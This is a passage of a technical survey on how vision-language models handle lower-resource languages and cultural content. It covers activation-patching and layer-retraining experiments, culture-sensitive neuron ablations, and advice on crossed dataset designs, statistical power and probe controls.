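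The content of the captions clearly affects the scores. In XM3600, French captions average 12.3 words and English ones 9.4, and MetaCLIP 2 scores 84.4% in French and 69.4% in English. On Flickr30k-200, where the captions in other languages are translated from English, it scores higher in English (86.3%) than in French (82.2%). The French patch probably works better than the English one because the French captions describe the photographs more fully.

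Caption quality may also account for some of Swahili's low starting point, but it can't account for most of the gap. Thapliyal and colleagues' raters judged 70.0% of the Swahili captions good or better, the lowest share of all 36 languages. However, 98.7% of the Telugu captions met that standard, and MetaCLIP 2 still does poorly with them. Swahili also scores 35.3% on Flickr30k-200, far behind English.

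Two further results suggest that the patch adds information as well as repairing a faulty state. Patching in the English state raised MetaCLIP 2's average in the other five higher-resource languages from 79.8% to 85.8%. Those languages had little to repair, and the patched score is well above the 69.4% for English captions alone. The most likely explanation is that the last blocks combined two descriptions of the same photograph. In Bengali, too, the patched score of 79.3% was higher than the score for either caption alone.

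The other result comes from averaging captions' final vectors across the six higher-resource languages. Han and colleagues did this for both independently written and translated captions, so we can check how much extra content matters. The table compares the averages with the best single language, in percent.

| Model | Captions | Best single language | Average of six vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | Written independently (XM3600) | 86.5 (German) | 95.3 |
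| MetaCLIP 2 | Translated (Flickr30k-200) | 86.3 (English) | 83.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | Written independently (XM3600) | 78.2 (French) | 93.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | Translated (Flickr30k-200) | 86.4 (English) | 86.2 |

The average does much better than any one language when the captions are independent, but slightly worse than English alone when they are translations. Averaging translations still helps the weaker languages, perhaps by cancelling errors, but six versions of one description contain no more detail than the original. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the 88.0% for Swahili in the patching experiment is due in large part to having six people's descriptions of the photograph.

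### What the controls rule out

Replacing the summary state with random noise of the same size reduced MetaCLIP 2's average in the lower-resource languages to 1.6%, so merely disturbing the state doesn't help. Patching the state of a word in the middle of the caption raised the average only to 49.6%, compared with 73.4% for patching the summary state. The French patch also worked, so the effect isn't specific to English.

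The most informative control used the summary state of an English caption for a different photograph. Retrieval fell from 44.1% to 7.7%, and in SigLIP 2 from 21.7% to 5.2%. An English-looking state is therefore not enough unless it comes from a description of the right photograph. Han and colleagues take this as support for their account. But retrieval would also fall if the patch worked by supplying the English caption's content, because a caption for a different photograph supplies the wrong content.

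At least two explanations for the Swahili errors fit all of these results. The earlier blocks may fail to extract the Swahili caption's meaning, or they may extract it but encode it in a form that the last blocks can't use. The second explanation is closer to the idea of a path that strays. The English patch would raise the score in either case, because it provides the meaning in a usable form.

SigLIP 2 scores only 33.7% in German on XM3600, against 78.2% in French, although another version of the model did nearly as well in German as in English on *MultiInpaintCOCO*. The set-up, such as how the captions were prepared, may have lowered the German score. The English patch still raises it to as much as 76.5%. But a patch that bypasses the German caption would help regardless of what went wrong in processing that caption, so the gain does not identify the cause of the errors.

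The experiment shows that MetaCLIP 2's last three blocks can produce a good vector if they receive a good summary state, even with the Swahili words still present. Most of the damage must therefore happen earlier in the text network.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with a different patch that adds the average difference between English and Swahili summary states to every Swahili state. This would move the states towards the English region without adding anything about a particular photograph. If retrieval recovered, the meaning must already have been in the Swahili states. A retrained probe could also test whether those states encode, for example, the objects in a caption. Repeating the original patch with translated captions would remove the extra details, but the patch would still supply meaning that the model may have failed to extract from the Swahili.

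### Retraining the early layers

An experiment that gives the model no English caption at test time is better evidence that the later blocks can handle lower-resource languages. Han and colleagues retrained only the first four blocks of MetaCLIP 2's text network and the first three of SigLIP 2's, without using images. They machine-translated a million English captions from CC12M into the other ten languages, then trained the blocks to move each caption's final vector towards the average of the original model's vectors for all 11 versions.

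MetaCLIP 2's average in the lower-resource languages rose from 44.1% to 53.7%, and SigLIP 2's from 21.7% to 38.8%. Swahili rose from 22.1% to 42.1% in MetaCLIP 2, and Telugu from 5.2% to 31.9% in SigLIP 2. Higher-resource languages also improved slightly on average. The gains also appeared on Flickr30k-200, where differences in content between languages can't explain them.

So retraining the early blocks is enough to fix part of the problem, but this doesn't prove the problem starts there, because Han and colleagues didn't try retraining the same number of later blocks. The retraining also depended on data in the lower-resource languages. When they trained SigLIP 2's early blocks on the six higher-resource languages alone, its score in the lower-resource ones fell from 38.1% to 16% on a smaller validation set. This fits the view that the model needs to learn more of the languages themselves,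 not just a general way to bring languages closer together.

On CVQA, whose questions are about local pictures, the benefit nearly disappeared. MetaCLIP 2 gained 1.8 points in the lower-resource languages, while SigLIP 2 gained nothing in those languages and lost 3.4 points in the higher-resource ones. CVQA is a noisy test for dual encoders, but matching ordinary captions better evidently doesn't guarantee better answers about local culture.

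Han and colleagues did not compare layers, but Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so for generative VLMs in *Language-Specific Layer Matters*. They counted the neurons, or internal units, that were active in LLaVA and Qwen-VL when the same questions appeared in different languages. This number varied most between languages in the early layers. In deeper layers, the neurons active for other languages increasingly overlapped with those active for English.

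Their training method, PLAST, selects the layers where activity varies most between languages, which were the first five. It then trains only those layers to translate questions about a picture into English. On MMBench, a translated question-answering test, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 44.4% in Arabic and from 42.4% to 51.9% in Turkish, and fell from 64.7% to 64.2% in English. On a test with less common languages, the score rose from 21.9% to 36.7% in Romanian and from 5.8% to 10.7% in Hindi, which is still too low for the model to be of much use in Hindi.

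Training the first five layers gave a higher average than training fewer layers, more layers or randomly chosen layers. This supports the idea that early layers matter most for understanding a question's language, although the neuron counts alone would not have shown it. But training made LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly worse in Portuguese, Chinese and English on MMMB, a second translated test. Fan and colleagues also tested only old models, with up to 13 billion parameters.

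### A meaning space shared across languages

Research on language models supports the idea that later layers can serve many languages. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model's middle layers represent inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, even when the inputs are in different languages or when one is an image and the other a caption. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central "hub" in the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other senses.

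They compared the internal states of several language models for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. The states were more alike for translations than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, its states from layer 17 to about layer 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. Baichuan 2, trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern. In BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, neither language dominated, but translations still had similar states.

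Similar states could be a by-product of training that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also intervened. As Llama 3 continued Spanish or Chinese text, they added the difference between its states for "good" and "bad" to its internal states. The English words changed the sentiment of the text about as well as Spanish or Chinese words did. They also showed Chameleon, a generative VLM, two coloured areas and replaced its internal states for one area with a vector based on the English word for a third colour. At the best layer, the model then named both the new colour and the untouched one correctly more than 80% of the time. This is causal evidence that images and English words share a space in Chameleon, but the test covered only four simple colours and did not try colour words from other languages.

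Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to separate a word's meaning from its language. They ran Llama 2 on a prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian, and copied its state into a run that was translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. When they copied the state from an early layer, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Copying from layers 12 to 16 changed the answer to "lemon" in Italian, and copying from later layers changed it to "book" in Italian. Language and meaning therefore entered the state at different depths, and the researchers could change one without the other.

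Averaging a word's states over several languages also improved the translations. The inputs were single words with the same meaning, so the gain could not have come from extra details about a picture, as it could have in Han and colleagues' experiment. It may have come from words that are ambiguous in one language but clear in another.

Han and colleagues' measurements suggest that lower-resource languages are only partly included in such a space. In MetaCLIP 2's last block, the average similarity between states, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.575 for two higher-resource languages and 0.458 for a higher-resource and a lower-resource language. Retraining the early blocks raised the second figure to 0.556. Differences in what the captions mention lower both figures, but they can't explain the rise, because the captions stayed the same.

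A shared space could also cause problems if one language dominates it. Wu and colleagues cite a conjecture that models may carry biases from their dominant language into others. For instance, if a VLM processed a Hausa sentence mostly in English terms, it might lose the Hausa sense of "in front of" before locating the object in the picture.

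## Neurons that respond to particular cultures

A VLM might use partly different neurons for questions about India and questions about Brazil, even if every question is in English. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in three generative VLMs: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They then used ablation to test whether the models depend on them.

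Their questions come from CVQA, the multiple-choice test about local pictures. One picture shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery, and the model has to choose the festival at which people usually eat it. The researchers treated each of CVQA's country-language pairs as a culture, a shortcut that has drawbacks. They then merged the six pairs from India into one group, the four from Indonesia into another and the seven Spanish-speaking pairs into a third, which left 25 groups in total.

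### From firing rates to ablation

The neurons are units in the MLP blocks of each VLM's language model. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token (a small piece of the question or the picture) separately. A neuron fires on a token if its activation is above zero.

In the first step, the researchers ran each model on 5,178 questions, about half of the set, and kept the ones it answered correctly. For every neuron and every group $c$, they calculated a firing rate:

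$$P_c = \frac{K_c}{T_c}$$

$T_c$ is the number of tokens in the group's correctly answered questions, and $K_c$ is the number of those tokens on which the neuron fired. In the second step, they computed each neuron's selectivity from its 25 firing rates and picked the top 1% of neurons for each group, about 5,300 in Qwen. In the third step, they set the neurons picked for one group to zero and tested the model on the other 5,196 questions. If the neurons picked for Japan matter especially for Japan, accuracy should fall more on the Japanese questions than on the rest.

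### Two ways to score selectivity

The researchers' own score, ConAct (an earlier version of the paper calls it CAS), assigns each neuron to the group for which it fires most often. The score is the firing rate for that group minus the rate for the runner-up:

$$s = P_{\text{top}} - P_{\text{second}}$$

An older method, which other researchers developed to find language-specific neurons, uses entropy. It divides a neuron's firing rates by their sum to get shares $\tilde{P}_c$, and measures how evenly the shares are spread:

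$$H = -\sum_c \tilde{P}_c \log \tilde{P}_c$$

A neuron with low entropy fires mostly for a few groups. The table compares the two scores for three invented neurons and three groups. With three groups, the highest possible entropy is 1.10.

| Neuron | Japan | South Korea | Brazil | ConAct | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.08 |
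| C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Neuron A is selective by both measures. Neuron C fires for both Japan and South Korea, so its entropy is low, but its ConAct score is also very low because its firing doesn't separate the two. Neuron B fires often for every group and somewhat more for Japan, a difference that counts as selectivity under ConAct but not under entropy.

ConAct therefore leaves out neurons that two cultures share, so no neuron can belong to two groups. This makes ablation more likely to affect only one group. The entropy method, as Zhao and colleagues applied it, favors overlap. It first selects a pool of at most 5% of all neurons and then picks 1% of all neurons from that pool for each of the 25 groups, so the average neuron in the pool belongs to at least five groups. Comparing the two methods therefore partly means comparing separate sets with overlapping ones.

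### What ablation did to accuracy

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of answers that changed after the researchers switched off the neurons ConAct had picked.

| Model | Accuracy, matching group | Accuracy, other groups | Changed answers, matching group | Changed answers, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −5.5 | −0.6 | 12.6% | 4.3% |
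| Pangea | −4.3 | −0.7 | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 9.6% | 7.6% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of Qwen's answers, about as many as switching off another group's neurons did. This is good evidence that the effect in Qwen is specific to the matching group. Each group supplied both neurons and test questions, so the gap between matching and non-matching groups can't arise just because some groups' questions are easier to disrupt.

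In LLaVA, the gap is less than one point, perhaps because there were few neurons for ConAct to find. Only 0.03% of LLaVA's neurons have firing rates that vary between groups by more than their own average, compared with 12.3% in Qwen and 9.6% in Pangea. Pangea's language model, Qwen2-7B, is a direct predecessor of the one in Qwen2.5-VL, so the two clear results come from closely related models. LLaVA, which gave the weak result, is the only independent model.

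With the entropy method, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on both the matching group and the others, so the damage was general. In Qwen, the method slightly raised accuracy on both. A third method, which compares a neuron's activity for one group with its average over the groups, came close to ConAct in Qwen, with drops of 4.6 points on the matching group and 1.3 on the others. The researchers changed the definition of this method between versions of the paper but not its results, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

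### Where the neurons are

The paper is inconsistent about which layers contain these neurons. In the introduction, Zhao and colleagues write that they are concentrated in "mid-to-late layers". In the results, they report clusters in Qwen's first layer and in layers 6 to 8 of 28, with few neurons deeper. They later summarise the pattern as "early to mid decoder layers". The version published in March 2026 still contains both statements, and its abstract says only that the neurons cluster in specific layers "in a model-dependent way".

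This last description fits the data best, though the results also depend on the method used to select neurons. In LLaVA, ConAct picked relatively many neurons in the first seven layers, while the third method mostly picked neurons in layers 15 to 24. The paper therefore does not firmly establish whether a VLM uses cultural information early, while combining the picture with the question, or later, when selecting an answer. The researchers also did not examine the vision encoders or the attention heads, which move information between tokens.

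### What "culture-sensitive" can mean

Zhao and colleagues define culture-sensitive neurons as neurons that respond more to some cultural contexts than to others, without requiring them to be dedicated to culture. Firing rates could still differ between groups for several reasons that have little to do with culture.

The most serious of these problems is that question topics may differ between countries. If the Chinese questions were mostly about food and the Brazilian ones about sport, ConAct would pick food neurons for China, and switching them off would lower accuracy most on the held-out Chinese questions. According to the CVQA paper, its teams did write different kinds of questions. Balancing the topics across countries before computing the scores would settle whether the neurons respond to topic or culture. GeoDE, which shows the same kinds of object in different regions, could provide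 pictures for such a test.

Firing rates count picture tokens as well as words, so a neuron for dry landscapes or a certain style of photograph could be mistaken for a neuron for Egypt. The researchers say only that they split the questions roughly in half. If two questions about one picture ended up in different halves, the neurons could be tied to that particular picture. Keeping all questions about a picture in the same half would rule this out, and computing separate firing rates for words and pictures would show which of the two a neuron responds to.

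The questions are all in English, so a neuron's score can't come from a question being in Marathi or Korean. But they still contain local names, such as Makar Sankrant and Rakshabandhan in the options for the tilgul question, and a neuron might respond to those words wherever they appear. Questions that contain the same names but need no cultural knowledge would be a good control. The researchers also leave open whether their findings would hold for questions in local languages. CVQA includes such questions, so switching off the same neurons and asking the model those questions would test this directly.

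Using only correctly answered questions was meant to reduce noise, but it leaves little data for groups that a model handles badly. In the half of the data used to find neurons, Pangea answered only 22 of the 101 Japanese questions correctly, while guessing among four options would give about 25. The topics of those 22 questions will largely determine which neurons are identified as "Japanese" in Pangea. Repeating the selection with equal numbers of questions per group, including wrongly answered ones, would show whether the same neurons are selected.

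The two halves of the data also differ more than they should. Pangea scored 33.9% on one half of the Sri Lankan questions and 62.0% on the other, although Zhao and colleagues describe accuracy on the two halves as similar. With over 100 questions in each half, that difference is too large to be chance. Averaging over several random splits would solve the problem.

Finally, the results depend on how the researchers draw the groups. A neuron that fires for both China and Singapore scores low on ConAct when both are on the list, but might score high if Singapore were missing. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test in Qwen with the six Indian groups separated by language. Switching off a group's own neurons changed its accuracy by between −3.0 and +4.0 points, so at this level the neurons hardly distinguish one community from another. The largest gain was for Marathi, the group in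 the tilgul example, but it amounts to only four questions.

The losses were clearer for the seven Spanish-speaking countries, at 6.8 points for Mexico and 5.1 for Chile. But removing one country's neurons often changed between 7.5% and 12% of the answers about another, while removing Chile's own neurons changed 12.0% of the answers about Chile, so many of the neurons are probably involved in answering questions about several of these countries. Grouping the questions by topic instead of country would provide a useful comparison. If "food neurons" and "sport neurons" showed the same gap as "Mexican neurons", there would be little reason to treat culture as a special category inside the model.

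### Separating culture from language in text-only models

Three 2025 studies looked for culture neurons in text-only language models, where culture is even harder to separate from language. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) used the entropy method twice on each of four models, first on Wikipedia text to find language neurons and then on a collection of proverbs, survey answers, social norms and other cultural text to find culture neurons. The collection covers six cultures: Danish, German, English, Persian, Russian and Chinese. They then removed every language neuron from the matching culture's set.

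On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were left, and the paper calls these "pure". Switching them off in Llama 3.1 made the model worse at predicting text from the matching culture. The effect was 76.3% as large as that of switching off all the culture neurons. Predictions of other cultures' text hardly changed.

The subtraction removes neurons that respond to German in general, but the remaining neurons may not be specific to German culture. The German survey statements and proverbs differ from German Wikipedia in style as well as content, so some "pure" neurons may respond to informal German. The study also never varies culture while holding language constant. An obvious control would be English text about German customs, which should activate a neuron for German culture but not one for a German style of writing. In the published abstract, Namazifard and Galke Poech (Galke's name there)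 write that culture neurons work "largely independently" of language neurons, whereas the earlier version had "independently".

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce the result in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B, one of the same models. After the subtraction, only 60 of 412 Danish neurons and 80 of 477 German ones remained, and switching off the pure neurons had little effect. They suspect that most of the original culture neurons were really language neurons. The different model version, or settings such as text length, could also explain the failure.

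Their own method works with English questions from BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in 16 cultures, such as what preschool children in the UK usually eat as a snack. Instead of counting how often a neuron fires, they estimate how much it contributes to the right answer:

$$s = n \cdot \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$ for question $x$. The product approximates how much that probability would drop if the activation were set to zero. The researchers can calculate it for all neurons at once instead of switching them off one by one.

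They also included two controls that the VLM study lacks. First, they tested each neuron with the question deleted, leaving only the answer options and instructions, and subtracted this score from the neuron's original score. This removes neurons that merely help with multiple-choice tests. Second, they wrote short reading exercises in which the answer is a country named in the passage, then discarded the neurons that contributed most to those. This should remove neurons that only respond to a country's name, such as "Mexico".

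The neurons that remained important across cultures made up less than 1% of the total. Switching them off reduced Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 64.2% to 37.9% on BLEnD topics that the researchers had not used to find the neurons, compared with 63.6% after switching off random neurons. Its accuracy at recognising paraphrases stayed at about 78%. The neurons were less specific to culture in Llama 3.1 8B, where switching them off reduced accuracy on a test of common sense from 76.7% to 52.0%.

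Yamamoto and colleagues' results also suggest that at least some of the neurons they found using English questions matter in other languages. When they asked Gemma 3 12B short-answer questions in each culture's own language, switching off these neurons lowered its accuracy from 51.1% to 42.8%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 49.1%.

Removing the neurons tied to a single country usually lowered accuracy most on questions about that country, and often nearly as much on questions about related countries. Removing Mexico's neurons hurt the answers about Mexico most and those about Spain second most. The neurons don't seem to act as a general signal for a country, though. The top neuron for Iran contributed positively to only 38% of the Iranian questions tested, which suggests that it helps with particular pieces of knowledge.

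The two studies also differ in where they found the neurons, which were mainly in the upper layers for Namazifard and Galke and in the early to middle layers for Yamamoto and colleagues. The upper layers of a language model turn its internal state back into words, so counting firing on every token may pick up neurons for typical wording, while a method based on right answers favours neurons that help to recall facts. Zhao and colleagues also counted firing on every token, so their selection could have the same problem.

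Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, come closest to separating the influence of language from that of culture. They took question templates from BLEnD, such as one about the age at which children start preschool, and asked about both the United States and China in both English and Chinese. Across eight models, accuracy on the questions about China was 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English. For Indonesia, the local language had an advantage of 15.7 points, but for Iran it had none.

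To look for a cause inside the models, they listed the most active neurons for each question and calculated what share of those in the Chinese version were missing from the English one:

$$p = \frac{|N_{\text{zh}} \setminus N_{\text{en}}|}{|N_{\text{zh}}|}$$

In the two models the researchers examined, this share was generally higher for questions about a language's own culture when the model also answered those questions better in that language. Spanish was an exception. The templates keep the topics the same, so the pattern can't come from one country having more questions about food. But the pattern is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't switch off these neurons to see whether the advantage disappeared.

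A VLM version of this design would vary the language of the question and the origin of the picture independently while keeping the topic fixed. It would also have to examine attention heads, not just MLP neurons, because *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) proposes that attention heads help retrieve cultural knowledge stored in the MLP blocks. If so, a VLM could fail a question about the sweet tilgul even though it has stored the relevant knowledge, because the heads don't retrieve that knowledge in response to the picture.

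## Choosing datasets for a probing study

A researcher should choose data based on the claim she hopes to publish. The claim "MetaCLIP 2 represents number" covers every language and place, and no existing dataset could support it. With a narrower claim, such as "MetaCLIP 2 separates one animal from several in English and Swahili captions of photographs from the United States and Kenya", she can look for data that vary those languages and places. If she finds no suitable photographs from Kenya, she has to collect some or take Kenya out of the claim.

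A table of the combinations a study covers makes such gaps easy to see. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of image generators, includes such a table. Its prompts are in four languages and name either no country or one of four. English prompts cover all five options, but Thai and Hindi prompts cover only three each. The study can therefore compare English and Thai prompts about Thailand, but has no Hindi prompts about Thailand.

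### Crossing language with image origin

Language and image origin usually change together. In the web data that Basu and colleagues examined, for example, South American photographs were far more common with Spanish captions than with English ones. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) points out that in multilingual question sets such as CVQA, the questions, images, topics and cultural contexts can all differ between languages, which makes a gap in accuracy hard to explain. A crossed design addresses this by pairing every language with images from every place. The accuracies in this example are invented.

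| | Western images | East African images | Loss from changing the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Swahili text | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Loss from changing the language | 20 | 12 | |

A researcher who tests only English text with Western images and Swahili text with East African images, and finds a 22-point gap, can't tell how much of it comes from the language and how much from the images. If she also tests English with East African images and Swahili with Western ones, she can see that switching from English to Swahili lowers the score by 20 points on Western images and 12 on East African ones, while switching from Western to East African images lowers it by 10 points in English and 2 in Swahili.

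The effect of the images is 8 points smaller in Swahili, so the effects of image and language can't be reported separately. This may be because a model that misreads the caption gets the item wrong whatever the photograph shows, so an unfamiliar scene can't lower its accuracy much further. MaRVL's Mandarin results had the same pattern.

XM3600 already crosses caption language with photograph region. Thapliyal and colleagues recorded the region for which they selected each photograph, and people captioned nearly all the photographs in all 36 languages. A researcher can therefore compare Swahili and English captions on photographs selected for Swahili-speaking regions and on those selected for English-speaking regions. Hindi is an exception because its 100 photographs could come from anywhere in the world. The selection program had already assigned the suitable photographs to Bengali and Telugu.

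### An experiment with prompts, training text and images

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, varied the prompt language, the languages of the training text and the origin of the images. They built versions of LLaVA on two language models of the same size, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, each trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2's training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mix of the two.

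The models named household objects from Dollar Street, answered multiple-choice questions about pictures, and named the emotion that a work of art evokes. The researchers measured bias as accuracy on the Western part of each task (North America and Western Europe) divided by accuracy on the East Asian part, so 1 means no bias and 2 means the model is right twice as often on the Western part. The table gives the bias for the narrower comparison of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom with China. For art, it compares labels from English and Chinese speakers.

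| Language model | Prompt | Household objects | Picture questions | Emotions in art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | English | 1.13 | 1.48 | 2.20 |
| Llama 2 | Chinese | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
| Baichuan 2 | English | 1.07 | 1.45 | 1.98 |
| Baichuan 2 | Chinese | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.16 |

On art, prompt language and language model both had significant effects. Chinese prompts reduced the bias with either language model, and Baichuan 2 reduced it with either prompt language. On picture questions, only the combination of Baichuan 2 and Chinese prompts reduced the bias. Its bias was significantly lower than that of Llama 2 with Chinese prompts (p = 0.044) and Baichuan 2 with English prompts (p = 0.011). On household objects, switching language models had no significant effect, and Chinese prompts significantly increased Baichuan 2's bias (p = 0.035).

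The paper lists two results alongside its significant reductions, though neither is significant at the 0.05 level. One is a drop from 1.29 to 1.16 on picture questions from a wider set of countries (p = 0.218). The other is the effect of switching to Baichuan 2 with English prompts on works of art that one group of speakers found positive and the other negative (p = 0.081). The full results include 48 such tests. Two or three of them would fall below 0.05 by chance even if nothing had an effect, so the p-values of 0.035 and 0.044 are weak evidence.

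A ratio can also fall because a model gets worse on Western images. With Baichuan 2, switching to Chinese prompts raised accuracy on questions about China from 42.8% to 47.6% and lowered it on the Western questions from 62.0% to 55.5%. About half of the reduction in bias came from that loss. Ananthram and colleagues also tested existing VLMs and report that Chinese prompts reduced the bias in 15 of 30 cases. In one of those, the model prompted in Chinese correctly named only 0.4% of the household objects from either region. Studies should therefore report both accuracies and their ratio.

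The effect of image origin is the least certain. Nearly all the Western picture questions come from A-OKVQA, whose questions English speakers wrote about COCO photographs, while the East Asian ones come from CVQA. Image origin therefore varies with the dataset, its question writers and its difficulty. The LLaVA recipe also includes 157,712 training examples about COCO images, which may have given the models an advantage on the Western questions. Dollar Street, which supplies both groups of household objects, shows a much smaller bias. The art task doesn't vary image origin, since both groups of speakers labelled the same works.

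The comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the training text either. The two language models also differ in vocabulary and probably in later training, and neither developer says much about what its training text contained. Still, every comparison between language models or prompts uses the same pictures, so the results for art are good evidence that some difference in the language model or prompt changes how a VLM interprets an image.

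### What the main datasets can support

The table compares datasets by the claim each can support. The group sizes are averages, and actual groups can be much larger or smaller.

| Dataset | What varies | What stays fixed | Size of each group | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XM3600 | Caption language and image region, crossed | The photographs, across languages | 100 photographs per region | How much of a large gap comes from language and how much from region |
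| *MultiInpaintCOCO* | Language | The pictures and, nearly, the meaning | 953 pairs per language | Whether a model matches small details equally well across languages, in mostly North American scenes |
| GeoDE | Region | 40 kinds of object | About 10,300 photographs per region | Whether a model recognises common objects equally well across regions |
| Dollar Street | Country and household income | Kinds of household item | About 610 photographs per country | Whether recognition differs with country or income |
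| MaRVL | Language, concepts and pictures together | The task and the writing procedure | About 280 statements per language | Whether a model can reason in a language about concepts its speakers chose |
| CVQA | Country, and local language against English | The picture and question, across the two languages | About 270 questions per country-language pair | Whether asking in the local language changes the answers |
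| CROPE | Culture-specific concepts | English questions | 1,060 questions in total | Whether a model recognises such concepts when the language is not an obstacle |

When a dataset varies only where its images were taken, a researcher can sometimes add language as a second factor with little work by translating the labels. Ananthram and colleagues did this for Dollar Street by having native speakers translate its 289 labels into Chinese. Translating GeoDE's 40 labels into Swahili would provide thousands of photographs for every combination of language and region. A test built this way can support claims about naming objects but not about longer captions.

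### How many items a comparison needs

At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 items and about 3 points with 953. XM3600's 100 photographs per region are therefore enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one.

Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on separate sets of items, the number needed in each group is roughly

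$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes 80% as the usual minimum. To detect a gap between 60% and 55%, a study needs about 1,500 items in each group.

In the invented example with English and Swahili, the images mattered 8 points less in Swahili. Detecting that difference would take about 830 items in each of the four combinations if each combination used different items. With 100 items in each, the margin of error would be about ±16 points, twice the difference itself.

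Card and colleagues explain that when a test set is too small, a measured difference usually has to be larger than the true difference to reach significance. If researchers publish mainly significant results, readers will see exaggerated gaps between languages.

Testing both languages on the same photographs reduces the number needed. McNemar's test then compares the languages using only the items that a model gets right in one and wrong in the other. If a model gets 10% of items right only in English and 5% right only in Swahili, about 470 photographs are enough to detect the 5-point gap. Photographs from two different regions can't be paired this way, so comparisons of image origin usually need more data than comparisons of language.

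Translations of the same item aren't independent evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for the models he analysed, but grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. Likewise, 100 photographs captioned in 14 languages don't provide 1,400 independent items.

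### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose a test has 900 English items and 100 Swahili ones, and a model scores 85% in English and 45% in Swahili, for a pooled score of 81%. If a new version scores 87% in English and 30% in Swahili, the pooled score rises to 81.3% even though the model has become much worse in Swahili. Weighting the two languages equally would show the drop (from 65% to 58.5%), but an equal average over many languages could still hide a weak one.

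Abtahi and Maksud's test has 192 generated pictures of one person doing something to another, with sentences in six languages that name either the person acting or the other person first. When the other person came first, one model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, judged only 6.8% of German and 6.0% of Turkish sentences correctly, although it did well on many sentences in the usual order. They give no overall score because an average over languages and word orders would have obscured this difference.

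### Native and translated captions

Translated captions keep the content the same across languages, so they suit a study of whether a model can process a language. But a search test with translated queries also measures the quality of the translation, so *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), a test of image and text search, instead uses the captions that native speakers wrote for XM3600.

A researcher who has both translated and newly written captions for the same images can measure the effects of language and content separately. Flickr30K, a collection of about 31,000 photographs, has both kinds in German. *MURAL* (2021) describes how other researchers had some of Flickr30K's English captions translated and paid people to write new German ones. Comparing probing results on the English and translated German captions measures the effect of the language, along with any translation errors. Comparing results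 on the translated and new German captions measures what changes when people describe the pictures themselves.

### Retrained probes and control tasks

In a crossed design with two languages and two regions, a researcher can train one linear probe on each of the four groups and test it on all four. Of the 16 scores, the four from probes tested on the group they were trained on show whether the property is decodable in that group. The other 12 show how well the probes transfer to other groups. Every probe should have the same number of training examples, or a group with more data will seem better represented in the model.

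Each retrained probe also needs its own control. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. Their method has four steps:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb.
2. Relabel the training and test sentences accordingly.
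3. Train a new probe on these labels. It can succeed only by memorising the label of each word.
4. Subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference is called selectivity.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have achieved its score mostly by memorising words.

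Control tasks can change the conclusions about a language. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) trained probes on seven text-only models in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. Raw accuracy on parts of speech was generally high. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, was positive in every layer for five of the languages, but not for Igbo. Aduah and Meyer attribute this to the small amount of text from Igbo's language family in the models' training data.

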